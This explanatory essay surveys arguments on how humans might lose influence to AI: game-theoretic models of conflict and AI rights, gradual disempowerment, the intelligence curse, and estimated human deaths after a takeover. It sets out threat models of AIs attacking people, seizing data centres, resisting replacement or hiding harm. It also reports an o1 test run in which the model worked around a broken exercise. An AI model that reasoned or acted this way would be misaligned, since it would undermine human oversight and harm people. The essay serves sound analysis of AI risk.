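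Their model treats people and AIs as two players, each of which can attack or leave the other alone. An attack is an attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting an AI down counts as one. If the other side attacks, a player gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the other side holds back, a player gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

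An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained. Suppose this right raises what an AI gets by obeying people who exploit it to 1,500, and leaves the people with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But this peace is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, they would have to give up 1,000 to make obeying as good as fighting for the AI. That would leave them with 2,999, so they would prefer the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. But an AI left alone would attack. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every concession leaves people with less.

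Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Without an enforceable contract, each side would do best to take what the other provides and give nothing back. If a court could make whichever side broke the contract pay damages, both would do best to keep it.

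| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates | What rational players do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War or peace, when AIs have no rights | 3,000 each | 0 for the cooperator, 5,000 for the attacker | 1,000 each | Both attack |
| One exchange without a contract | 3 each | 0 for the cooperator, 5 for the cheat | 1 each | No exchange |
| One exchange with a contract | 3 each | 2 each | 1 each | Both keep the bargain |

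A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A court can enforce small contracts, though, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. If payoffs are simply added together, a surprise attack gains 2,000 more than peace, and about 670 exchanges at 3 each would make up the difference. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of exchanges.

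Even then, trade gives a player a reason to stay peaceful only if it expects the other player to do the same. A player that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back, so two players who fear each other could end up in a war that neither wanted.

The model also applies better to workers than to owners. An AI would lose whatever only workers could make if it destroyed them, but it could seize owners' data centres and keep using them. Owners therefore can't count on their property's value to protect them, because that value is also the reason to take it.

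Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, for which a war with people would be risky. They accept that a much stronger system might not need people or be threatened by them, but add that even a superintelligence might not be that strong, since comparative advantage could keep people useful to it for a long time. That usefulness would protect people only if the value of their work stayed large compared with the gains from conquest, which Restrepo's ceiling on wages makes doubtful once compute is abundant.

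### What a settlement would be worth

Barnett expects that AIs with goals unlike ours would usually negotiate rather than fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some division that both prefer to fighting. Rational parties may still fight if they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep a bargain, or want something they can't divide. Barnett sees little reason to expect any of these problems between people and AIs.

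A settlement could still leave people with very little. Suppose people legally own 99% of all resources, but AIs would be certain to win a war that destroyed 2% of the total. The AIs would end up with 98% by fighting, so they would reject any settlement that gave them less. People could keep at most 2%, regardless of how much they legally owned.

Two per cent of a solar system would be immense, but AIs might make their demands while the economy was still confined to Earth. Housing everyone at Bangladesh's population density would take 4–5% of the world's land, and farms now use about a third. If the AIs would lose fewer resources in a war than people need to live on, a rational settlement might leave people too little to support everyone alive.

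Trust is also harder to establish than Barnett suggests. As AIs grew stronger, they would lose less in a war and have reason to reopen earlier bargains. People would foresee this and might prefer to fight while they could still win. Courts, or a balance of power among AIs, could hold the parties to the original terms, but people would then depend on the courts or that balance more than on their own bargaining strength.

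### Whether the same law would cover people

AIs could follow strict property law among themselves but exclude people from it. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects AIs to do this eventually if people don't lose their wealth fast enough in other ways. He notes that this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little power. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing a claim of ownership in crayon and waving it at the sea.

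Ben Thompson also finds it odd to imagine machines with such fantastic abilities still obeying the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of them. Even if people kept control, he expects that ideas about property would change a great deal in a world of such plenty.

The best reply is the argument from precedent, that AIs would leave human property alone for fear of losing their own. It is weakest when AIs could single out humans, which is the case people most need it to cover. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* acknowledges that a clear line between two groups makes robbery easier, because everybody can guess who will join in and where it will stop. AIs that took property only from humans might not fear for their own. Governments, for example, have seized the assets of enemy foreigners in wartime without abolishing property for their own citizens.

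The essay recommends blurring the line between humans and AIs. It says one body of law should cover everybody, and that it would help to have many kinds of machine, mixtures of human and machine, and extensive trade and friendship between them. If people and AIs owned shares in the same companies, for example, robbing the human shareholders would at least disrupt businesses that AIs depended on. This might give AIs considerably more reason not to exclude humans, but it would not help against a few systems strong enough to rewrite the rules together.

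### How a share shrinks without theft

People could also lose their share even if AIs always respected their property. Mowshowitz describes a dilemma. If AIs can't own anything, they will find it hard to do business, and the property system may stop working. If they can, those that aim for the highest returns will gradually acquire nearly all the capital.

Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%, which the AIs might have earned under contracts like Salib and Goldstein's. If AI wealth grows faster than human wealth by g a year, with continuous compounding, the two are equal after ln(99)/g years. For a gap of one percentage point, that is about 460 years. The table gives the times for larger gaps and smaller shares.

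| Gap in yearly growth | Years until people own 50% | Years until 10% | Years until 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 680 | 920 |
| 5 percentage points | 92 | 136 | 184 |
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 68 | 92 |
| 50 percentage points | 9 | 14 | 18 |

Even if both groups earned the same return, people's wealth would grow 10 points a year more slowly than AIs' if people spent a tenth of their wealth every year and AIs reinvested everything. People might not notice a problem. If their wealth grew by 20% a year and AIs' wealth by 30%, people would be about 10,000 times richer after 46 years, though their share of all wealth would have fallen to half.

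Some people would save as much as the AIs, and even a small group of them could preserve a large human share. Suppose the AIs start with 1% of all wealth and the owners of 1% of human wealth match their growth. Those owners would start with 0.99% of all wealth, almost as much as the AIs, and the two groups would grow together while everyone else fell behind. The human share would never drop below about half, but nearly all of it would eventually belong to those few savers, the concentration that Trammell and Patel predict.

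Those savers might also have less influence than their wealth suggests, because to keep up they could never spend much of it on anything they wanted. Trammell and Patel expect families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the fortune, so those heirs would own it without being free to decide what to do with it.

### Owning without controlling

An owner who can't understand her investments has to rely on whoever manages them. Trammell and Patel assume that AIs would do the investing, and that everybody with the same budget for advice would eventually get equally good advice. Mowshowitz objects that this assumes people could still make sensible decisions when surrounded by far superior minds. A manager with its own goals could follow every instruction exactly and still influence where the money goes by choosing which options to present.

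Kulveit adds that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that AIs would know before people which kinds would matter. Buying a little of everything through an index fund may not fully protect an owner, because such funds mostly hold public companies, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, by Trammell and Patel's count.

Shareholders today also own companies they don't understand. They rely on auditors, courts, rival advisers and the freedom to sell, and this usually works well enough. Owners could use AI auditors and advisers in the same way, and competition between them might expose a dishonest manager. But if the manager, auditors and advisers were all superintelligent, an owner couldn't check the auditors any better than she could check the manager. She would keep real control only if at least one of them was reliably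 working for her and she could tell which.

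## Competition could wear human influence away without a takeover

People could lose their influence even if no machine ever broke a law or seized a data centre. Companies, governments and individuals might each hand a little more work to AI because AI does it better, until nobody could take the work back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in detail. Most of the argument holds even if every AI does what its owner wants, though readers can easily miss this because the paper uses the word "aligned" for whole societies as well as for AI systems.

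### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because no economy, state or culture has ever been able to run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

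Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because she earns money too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did the work, most of that money would stop reaching workers. Unless governments redistributed it, people would have much less to spend, and therefore less influence over what firms make.

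Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that taxes wages has a reason to educate its workers. A ruler whose soldiers come from the general population can't mistreat it too badly, because the soldiers may refuse orders or join a revolt. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have much less reason to educate people or treat them well.

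Ideas and customs have also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an unstable, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for other models. A few lines of prompting could later make Llama 3.1 405B, an unrelated model, behave similarly.

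Competition explains why people would let this happen. A company that insists on human review of every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may go out of business. Countries face similar pressure from other countries' armies and economies. The process can even start before AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will then need the AI sooner.

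### Why the usual remedies might fail

Institutions often correct one another, as when a state regulates a market, but their influence on one another can also do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that made it easier to replace more workers.

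Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can then buy what they need, but they depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depends on their taxes. If the state also protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control of the state would help, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion.

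Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AIs may own. They expect these restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A country that kept its people in charge might also become weaker than countries that didn't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

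### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy, and may become much wealthier, but have less and less effect on what the economy does. Restrepo's model, in which wages are high but labour's share of income approaches zero, would fit this description. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states that govern them.

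In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich. This could happen if buyers outbid ordinary people for land, energy and raw materials to use for AI. Suppose a field can produce $1,000 worth of food a year, or $50,000 worth of computing if its owner covers it with solar panels. An owner who wants the most rent will choose the panels. If enough owners do the same, total output rises and so does the price of food. Products that mostly take thinking to make might stay cheap, because AI could do the thinking cheaply, so people could have endless entertainment and still be unable to afford a house. Suppliers might also stop making some necessities once human customers accounted for only a small part of their sales.

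Somebody has to control the money behind each bid. If every AI worked for a human owner, the owners of the solar panels would be outbidding other people. Most people could still end up hungry, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control of the land. AI uses could outbid everyone only if AIs held wealth for themselves, perhaps after slowly diluting people's share, or if companies and states pursued growth that no person directed. Kulveit and colleagues consider both possible. The relative disempowerment of most people therefore requires much weaker assumptions than the absolute disempowerment of everyone.

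### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain why those who stayed in control might neglect everyone else. They think states and companies care about ordinary people because people produce taxes or profits and can threaten those in power. Investing in schools, roads and courts pays off for a state because it makes citizens more productive. If AI did the producing, the state would get a better return by investing in data centres.

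Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which live mostly on revenue from a resource such as oil. Many resource-rich countries have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet in 2024 almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. War and misrule contributed, but Drago and Laine also blame incentives, because a government that can sell natural resources has little need for a skilled population to tax.

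Drago and Laine expect companies to reach the same position in stages. A firm first stops hiring junior staff, then dismisses them, then replaces their managers, and eventually the board may find that the company does better without a human chief executive. Each decision makes sense for a firm whose competitors are doing the same. Governments would then rely on taxes from AI companies. Company taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the company tax share to rise towards those oil shares.

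The evidence from resource states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource revenue of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. But child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would help people under AI, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. Even Oman, which gave its people clinics and schools, did not give them control of the government.

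Norway is a better precedent, because its citizens kept their say. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after an oil discovery but that fairly democratic ones did not. This is encouraging for established democracies, but Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources and needs Norwegians to staff its offices and army, so its experience can't show what a government would do if it didn't need its citizens at all.

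Some economists doubt parts of the resource curse. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, rejects the claim that more oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing, citing experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway. His objection is about industry, but Drago and Laine's argument is mainly about how rulers treat people they don't need.

An oil exporter can sell to foreigners and ignore customers at home, but AI companies still earn money from domestic firms that serve ordinary people. Drago and Laine expect this dependence to fade as people lose their incomes and companies trade more with one another. In other ways, AI is more dangerous than oil. Oil runs out or loses its market, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials a ruler depends on, which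 oil can't do.

### From scheduling a power grid to losing control of it

Suppose a government lets an AI system decide each day which power stations run. Engineers compare its schedules with their own for a year, find that the AI's schedules save fuel and prevent blackouts, and stop checking most of them.

Then a heatwave causes a power shortage. The ministry also lets the system decide who loses power, with instructions to keep economic losses low. A data centre would lose $2,000 for every megawatt-hour it went without, and a suburb would lose $500, so the system follows its instructions by cutting off the suburb.

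Over the next twenty years the engineers retire, and universities stop training new ones. Factories and water pumps adjust to the system's schedules minute by minute. The minister reads a summary that another AI wrote, and she would need a third AI to check it. Data-centre owners now pay a large part of the country's taxes and threaten to move abroad if the priorities change. Voters elect a government that promised to put homes first. But its officials can't tell what the change would break, and the treasury can't do without the owners' taxes.

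| Stage | What officials can still do | Does it require a misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI schedules power stations | Compare its plans with their own and overrule it | No |
| AI decides who loses power | Change the goal it follows | No |
| Officials can't check its choices themselves | Ask other AIs to check them | No |
| Officials can't afford to reverse its choices | Give new orders and accept the cost | No |
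| The system doesn't carry out new orders | Replace it, if anybody still knows how | Yes, unless it is obeying somebody else |

An aligned system would carry out the new government's orders and could help plan a return to human control. So in the stages that don't require misalignment, the obstacle for officials is the losses that reversing course would bring. Those losses could be large enough to make their authority meaningless, but a sufficiently determined government could still accept them. Misalignment would make the loss of human influence much harder to undo, because the system could hide the harm or resist replacement. A system that obeyed a powerful company instead of the government could do the same.

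Delegation passes Sienicki and Sienicki's test as long as people can take the task back. In the grid example, officials lose the ability to do so long before they lose the legal right to decide. The government could have kept that ability by employing some engineers and having them run the grid by hand a few times a year. This would cost money and bring no benefit in a normal year, so competition would create pressure to stop.

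### Whether advisers, owners and voters could stop it

If AI systems were aligned, people could ask them for help. An AI adviser could have warned the minister that her ministry was losing the ability to run the grid, and negotiated with the data-centre owners on residents' behalf. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could even increase people's effective control, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. On this view, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake, and people may be able to deal with problems as they appear.

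This seems right about many individual decisions, but it is less clear that everybody's advisers together could protect everybody's influence. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks advisers would help only slightly, because people share the world with companies and states that pursue their own goals. In his hypothetical example, people start with 60% of the world's agency, and companies and states have 20% each. If AI then made people ten times as effective, and companies and states a hundred times as effective, people's share would fall to about 13%, even if every adviser were perfectly loyal.

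Those multipliers are invented, but they illustrate why finite compute matters. An adviser with little compute may be outmatched by a company that can run a million copies of a similar system. Advisers might therefore need comparable resources as well as alignment. Warnings may also fail for ordinary political reasons. Governments have had clear scientific advice about climate change for decades and have still found it hard to act together.

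The podcast host Rob Wiblin, interviewing *Gradual Disempowerment*'s co-author David Duvenaud, objects that people aren't losing income if they own and operate all the AIs. That is true of people taken together, but it doesn't help those who own very little. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts even rule by one billionaire through obedient AI, arguing that humanity's potential would technically survive. Nearly everyone else would still have lost their influence.

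Voters have a better claim than owners to act for everybody. In his original essay *The Intelligence Curse*, which he has since replaced with another of the same title, Drago wrote that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out, though he thought governments weren't ready. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could fail, in a scenario where elections continue but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend, and power moves to the systems that produce the recommendations.

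Formal control probably matters more than this scenario suggests. A parliament that ratifies every AI recommendation can stop doing so after the next election if the police and army still obey it. Automating the security forces therefore looks more dangerous than letting AI draft legislation. People could recover from bad laws more easily than from a government that no longer needed anyone's cooperation to stay in power.

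The public might also resist much earlier. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for treating society as a passive onlooker and including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who lose from it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have already struck over AI. Many workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

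Jedlička's criticism weakens the prediction that people would slide into powerlessness without noticing, but it does less to weaken the claim that they would lose. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes have worked because employers needed the strikers. Resistance would be most likely to succeed early, while people's work still mattered, and its lasting effect would depend on whether it produced laws and institutions that didn't rely on that work.

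### Models and measurements so far

Most of the research that followed has developed the idea without testing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a flowchart from general AI, through the loss of jobs, to people who can't afford to survive. It gives no probabilities for the steps, but it suggests that much of the protection would have to come after deployment, by making sure people's needs were met.

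In *Memetic Capture* (2026), the loss of human influence starts with culture. Distorted values lead to bad politics, which leads to weak regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distorts values further. As evidence, the paper says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results, but the work it cites for this is from 2014 and can't establish much about the years since. The proposed order also conflicts with the grid example, where the loss starts with an efficient piece of administration and culture hardly matters.

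*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measurement because it studies people's actual use of language models. It looks for "situational disempowerment", which includes cases where the values expressed in a person's work with AI differ from those they would have expressed alone. It connects this to the larger thesis by considering teams of people and AI, which would probably compete with unaided workers before fully autonomous AI did. If these teams won because they were more efficient, but their work systematically reflected values their human members didn't hold, important work could drift away from human values while people were still doing some of it. Conversations can reveal these differences in values, but not whether a whole economy or government has become harder to steer.

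Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for that purpose, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. These would track how much people delegate, but delegation can rise while people keep full control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that, even for military systems alone, the concept needs a formal definition before anyone can reliably detect the process.

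Resource states remain the best evidence from whole societies, but they only show how a government's sources of revenue affect its treatment of citizens. Researchers could test another link directly by measuring whether people can take back the tasks they delegate. For example, an electricity regulator could switch off the AI scheduler in one region for a day, under safe conditions, and record whether human staff could keep the power on and change the priorities. If staff did worse each year, they would be losing the ability to take back control, even if the grid worked better than ever.

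## Superintelligences might leave people comfortable but with little say

If superintelligences controlled nearly all energy and compute, they could keep every living person comfortable with a tiny share of those resources. Researchers disagree about whether superintelligences would do even this. The researchers' reasons also bear on how much influence the survivors would have, because keeping people alive may take very few resources, while sharing power with them may mean giving up a great deal.

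### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky disputes the claim, made by some advocates of rapid AI development, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap so that light still reached Earth, but this would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of $170 billion, roughly the fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to a stranger unless he wants something that the money would achieve.

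Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible purchases than that. People also couldn't count on buying the light, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that their work would be worth as much to a superintelligence as the light.

Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is refuting only one step, the inference that Earth is safe because the solar system is large. His argument leaves open whether a superintelligence would care about people at all, though he thinks for other reasons that it wouldn't. If it did care, the size of the solar system would again hardly matter, because human bodies run on such a small fraction of the Sun's output that the same fraction of Arnault's fortune would be less than a twentieth of a cent.

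Yudkowsky expects at least one superintelligence to want all the light it could get, because AI companies train their systems on hard problems, which teaches them persistence. He gives the example of a hacking exercise in OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, where the server that o1 had to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the server and made it print the answer. A company that built an unambitious AI would probably consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a tireless one to do its work.

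### What an AI would gain by killing people

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, lists what an indifferent superintelligence would gain by killing everyone. It could use the Sun's energy and burn the biosphere for fuel. It would also remove a possible threat, because people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and Soares thinks killing them all would be easier than watching them.

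In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano objects that it gives no estimate of how large these gains are. He guesses that killing people would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. Sparing them would mainly slow the AI down, since industrialising as fast as possible would ruin the climate people need. He guesses that the delay from keeping Earth livable would be closer to a month than a year.

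A month does seem to be worth very little on that scale. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, says in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that about four billion galaxies are within reach. He adds in a comment that, because the universe is expanding, every few years of delay would put one more permanently out of reach. If that happens every three years, a month's delay would lose about seven trillionths of the total.

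Watching people would also take little energy, as another commenter told Soares. If every person had an AI guard that ran 10¹⁶ operations a second, each guard would use about three kilowatts with today's chips, and eight billion of them would use 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. So the fear that people might build a rival superintelligence is a weak reason for a secure AI to kill them, but a good reason to guard them forever and stop them from building anything powerful.

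When so few resources are at stake, even a very weak preference could determine the outcome. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that to preserve the environment, and would probably spend more than that to help aliens or show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

### A slight concern for weaker agents

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about satisfying the preferences of existing weaker agents. Soares calls this "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word suggests too much. The strength of this concern is roughly the fraction of its resources an agent would use to act on it. Christiano thinks people would use well over a millionth of their resources to help whatever weak agents happened to exist, and he sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would use less than a trillionth.

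Christiano has two main reasons. First, human preferences are a messy mixture, and evolution made some of them kind without being designed to. If an AI's preferences are similarly messy, they have many chances to include a little kindness. Second, AIs learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well. This training might produce only the appearance of kindness, but he doesn't see why it would be less likely than evolution to produce real kindness.

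Soares replies that there are many ways to satisfy someone's preferences, and most of them could go badly. For example, if an AI granted every wish, only the most careful people would survive. The AI would also have to decide what a baby wants, and whether the baby wants to grow up. People might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would have hated at the start.

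He also doubts that people are pseudokind. He thinks that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would rather teach the aliens friendship than give them what they wanted. An AI might similarly spend a trillionth of its resources on a version of humanity that it liked better.

Christiano thinks ordinary concern for others guards against this, because someone who wants to help usually tries something else if the other person hates the help. In practice, respecting people's preferences often means letting them decide for themselves. After this exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself, though he still found a good outcome unlikely.

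Their disagreement matters even more for influence than for survival. An AI that asked people what they wanted and accepted their answer would leave them in charge of at least their own affairs. With the same trillionth of its resources, it could instead satisfy its own idea of their preferences, keeping everyone healthy and entertained without ever letting them decide anything.

### How likely survival is

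In his reply to Soares, Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is war between AIs. Waiting a few days to spare people would hardly matter to a whole society of AIs, but an AI at war could lose by waiting. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. Some AIs might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre.

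In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tries to put numbers on each cause. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. For example, the AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, or might never get around to such a low priority. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AIs would have a slight motive and that it would be enough. The table gives his guesses for what would happen after misaligned AIs took over.

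| Cause of death | Death toll | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes Earth unlivable | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die (includes extinction) | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance of many deaths (includes extinction) | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people die on average (includes extinction) | 25% |

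Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI changes her into a very different person against her will, so his figures already include the worst cases that Soares describes. He calls his notes low-effort, and the figures depend heavily on his first guess. One commenter accepts the form of the argument but gives at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care about people even slightly.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that industrial growth could kill people by accident, because they would fight back long before Earth became unlivable. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. None of these estimates is based on data, since nobody has observed a superintelligence, and their spread is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than any one of them. Even Greenblatt, who is among the more hopeful, assumes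 that the survivors of a takeover would be disempowered.

### Sparing people to reassure other powers

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them because of how others would respond. A commenter on Nesov's post suggests that it might want to show aliens, or its own later versions, that it could be trusted. If it destroyed its creators as soon as they were powerless, any weaker power that met it later would have reason to expect the same. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation run to test how it treated people once it seemed to have won. Greenblatt adds that aliens who cared about humans could pay the AI to keep people alive.

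These arguments can work even if the effect is small, because sparing people takes so few resources. But they require that other powers exist, that the AI expects to deal with them, and that they care about people in particular. The commenter who gave Greenblatt's argument 10–15% points out that aliens might be just as happy with a trillion contented beings of some other kind.

Other powers might also be satisfied with very little. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, which would preserve people in some sense but give them no control. An AI that wanted to look merciful would have to keep people alive and well, but it wouldn't have to consult them. People might do better if the AI wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, because it would have to honour its promises to them. But they would need to have obtained those promises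 while they still had something to bargain with.

### A good life on a fixed allotment

Nesov expects people to survive and live well but never to get more than a tiny share of the reachable universe. In *Levels of Doom* he distinguishes this outcome, permanent disempowerment, from extinction and from "eutopia", in which humanity gets a substantial part of the reachable universe.

Nesov thinks people would live well because superintelligences would have no use for them. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers want to get something out of them as cheaply as possible, and conquered peoples have often suffered for the same reason. A superintelligence would gain nothing from human labour, so it would have no motive to exploit anybody. Once it had decided to keep people, it could give them excellent medicine, housing and protection with a fraction of the energy and matter it had set aside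 for them. This requires some concern for people, which Nesov compares to the concern people would probably feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They wouldn't want to destroy it if sparing it was safe and took few resources.

People could not escape the limit on their resources through good government or clever technology. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so nobody living on a small allotment could grow into a mind equal to the strongest superintelligences. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out, a smaller store of energy would also mean shorter lives or fewer people.

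In a comment on the same post, Nesov gives a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20% chance of extinction, and perhaps a 1% chance of futures that warp humanity against its own wishes. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. These are personal estimates, and he doesn't derive them from anything.

One reader objects that this outcome requires AIs to value people by just the right amount. If they valued people slightly less, people would die out, and if they valued people slightly more, people would get real power. But comfort without power may not require such precise values. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives an example of preferences that would produce it, although he thinks an AI is unlikely to have them. Suppose an AI counts the death of a living person as a loss of 1 unit. It values what people would do with a star at 10 units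 and what it could do with the same star at 1,000.

This AI would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, which is as much as eight million stars are worth to it. So it would give up a lot to keep them alive. But it would lose 990 units by giving them a star they didn't need for survival, so it would never do that. Even if it valued each life a million times more, it would still keep every spare star. People would get real power only if the AI also valued what they would do with the stars, or valued their having a choice.

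Nesov concludes that people should delay building superintelligence. One galaxy moves out of reach every three years, so waiting a thousand years would lose only about 330 of the four billion galaxies, whereas people could lose nearly all of them by handing the universe to AIs. This comparison matters little to someone who mainly wants a long and pleasant life for the people now alive, many of whom AI-driven medicine might save.

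### Whether people need to be needed

Many people would gladly accept Nesov's outcome. A commenter on Soares's post says most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspects they would change their minds if they thought about it longer. If he is wrong, permanent disempowerment might not be much of a loss.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) makes the fullest case that people could live well without being useful. He imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. Machines would take people's jobs and could also make much of what people do in their free time unnecessary, because a pill could replace exercise and a robot might be a better parent. Bostrom takes seriously the worry that such a life would be empty, but he thinks people could still have intense pleasure and rich experiences,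 and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole.

This convincingly answers anyone who thinks a life has value only if other people depend on it. Retired people and children can live very good lives, and hardly anybody thinks less of a chess player because a computer could beat her. But a person can be unnecessary and still have a vote. Bostrom mostly assumes that the problems of government are also solved in his imagined world, so the book does not show that people could safely do without a say.

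People might also want what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls non-domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if they never use it. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets her do as she likes. She can do so only while he remains kind, so she has good reason to flatter him and avoid annoying him. To be free, she would need protection that didn't depend on his mood, such as a law she could enforce against him.

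Under Pettit's theory, people can be free without being needed or even powerful. A pensioner in a country with fair courts can be free, but a rich courtier whose king can ruin him at any moment is not.

### A settlement that cannot ask for more

Suppose a superintelligence allots eight billion people as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is about 22 megawatts each, roughly 9,000 times what the average person uses today. The people elect a parliament, write their own laws and divide the energy as they like. The superintelligence never interferes, but nothing the people do can increase their allotment.

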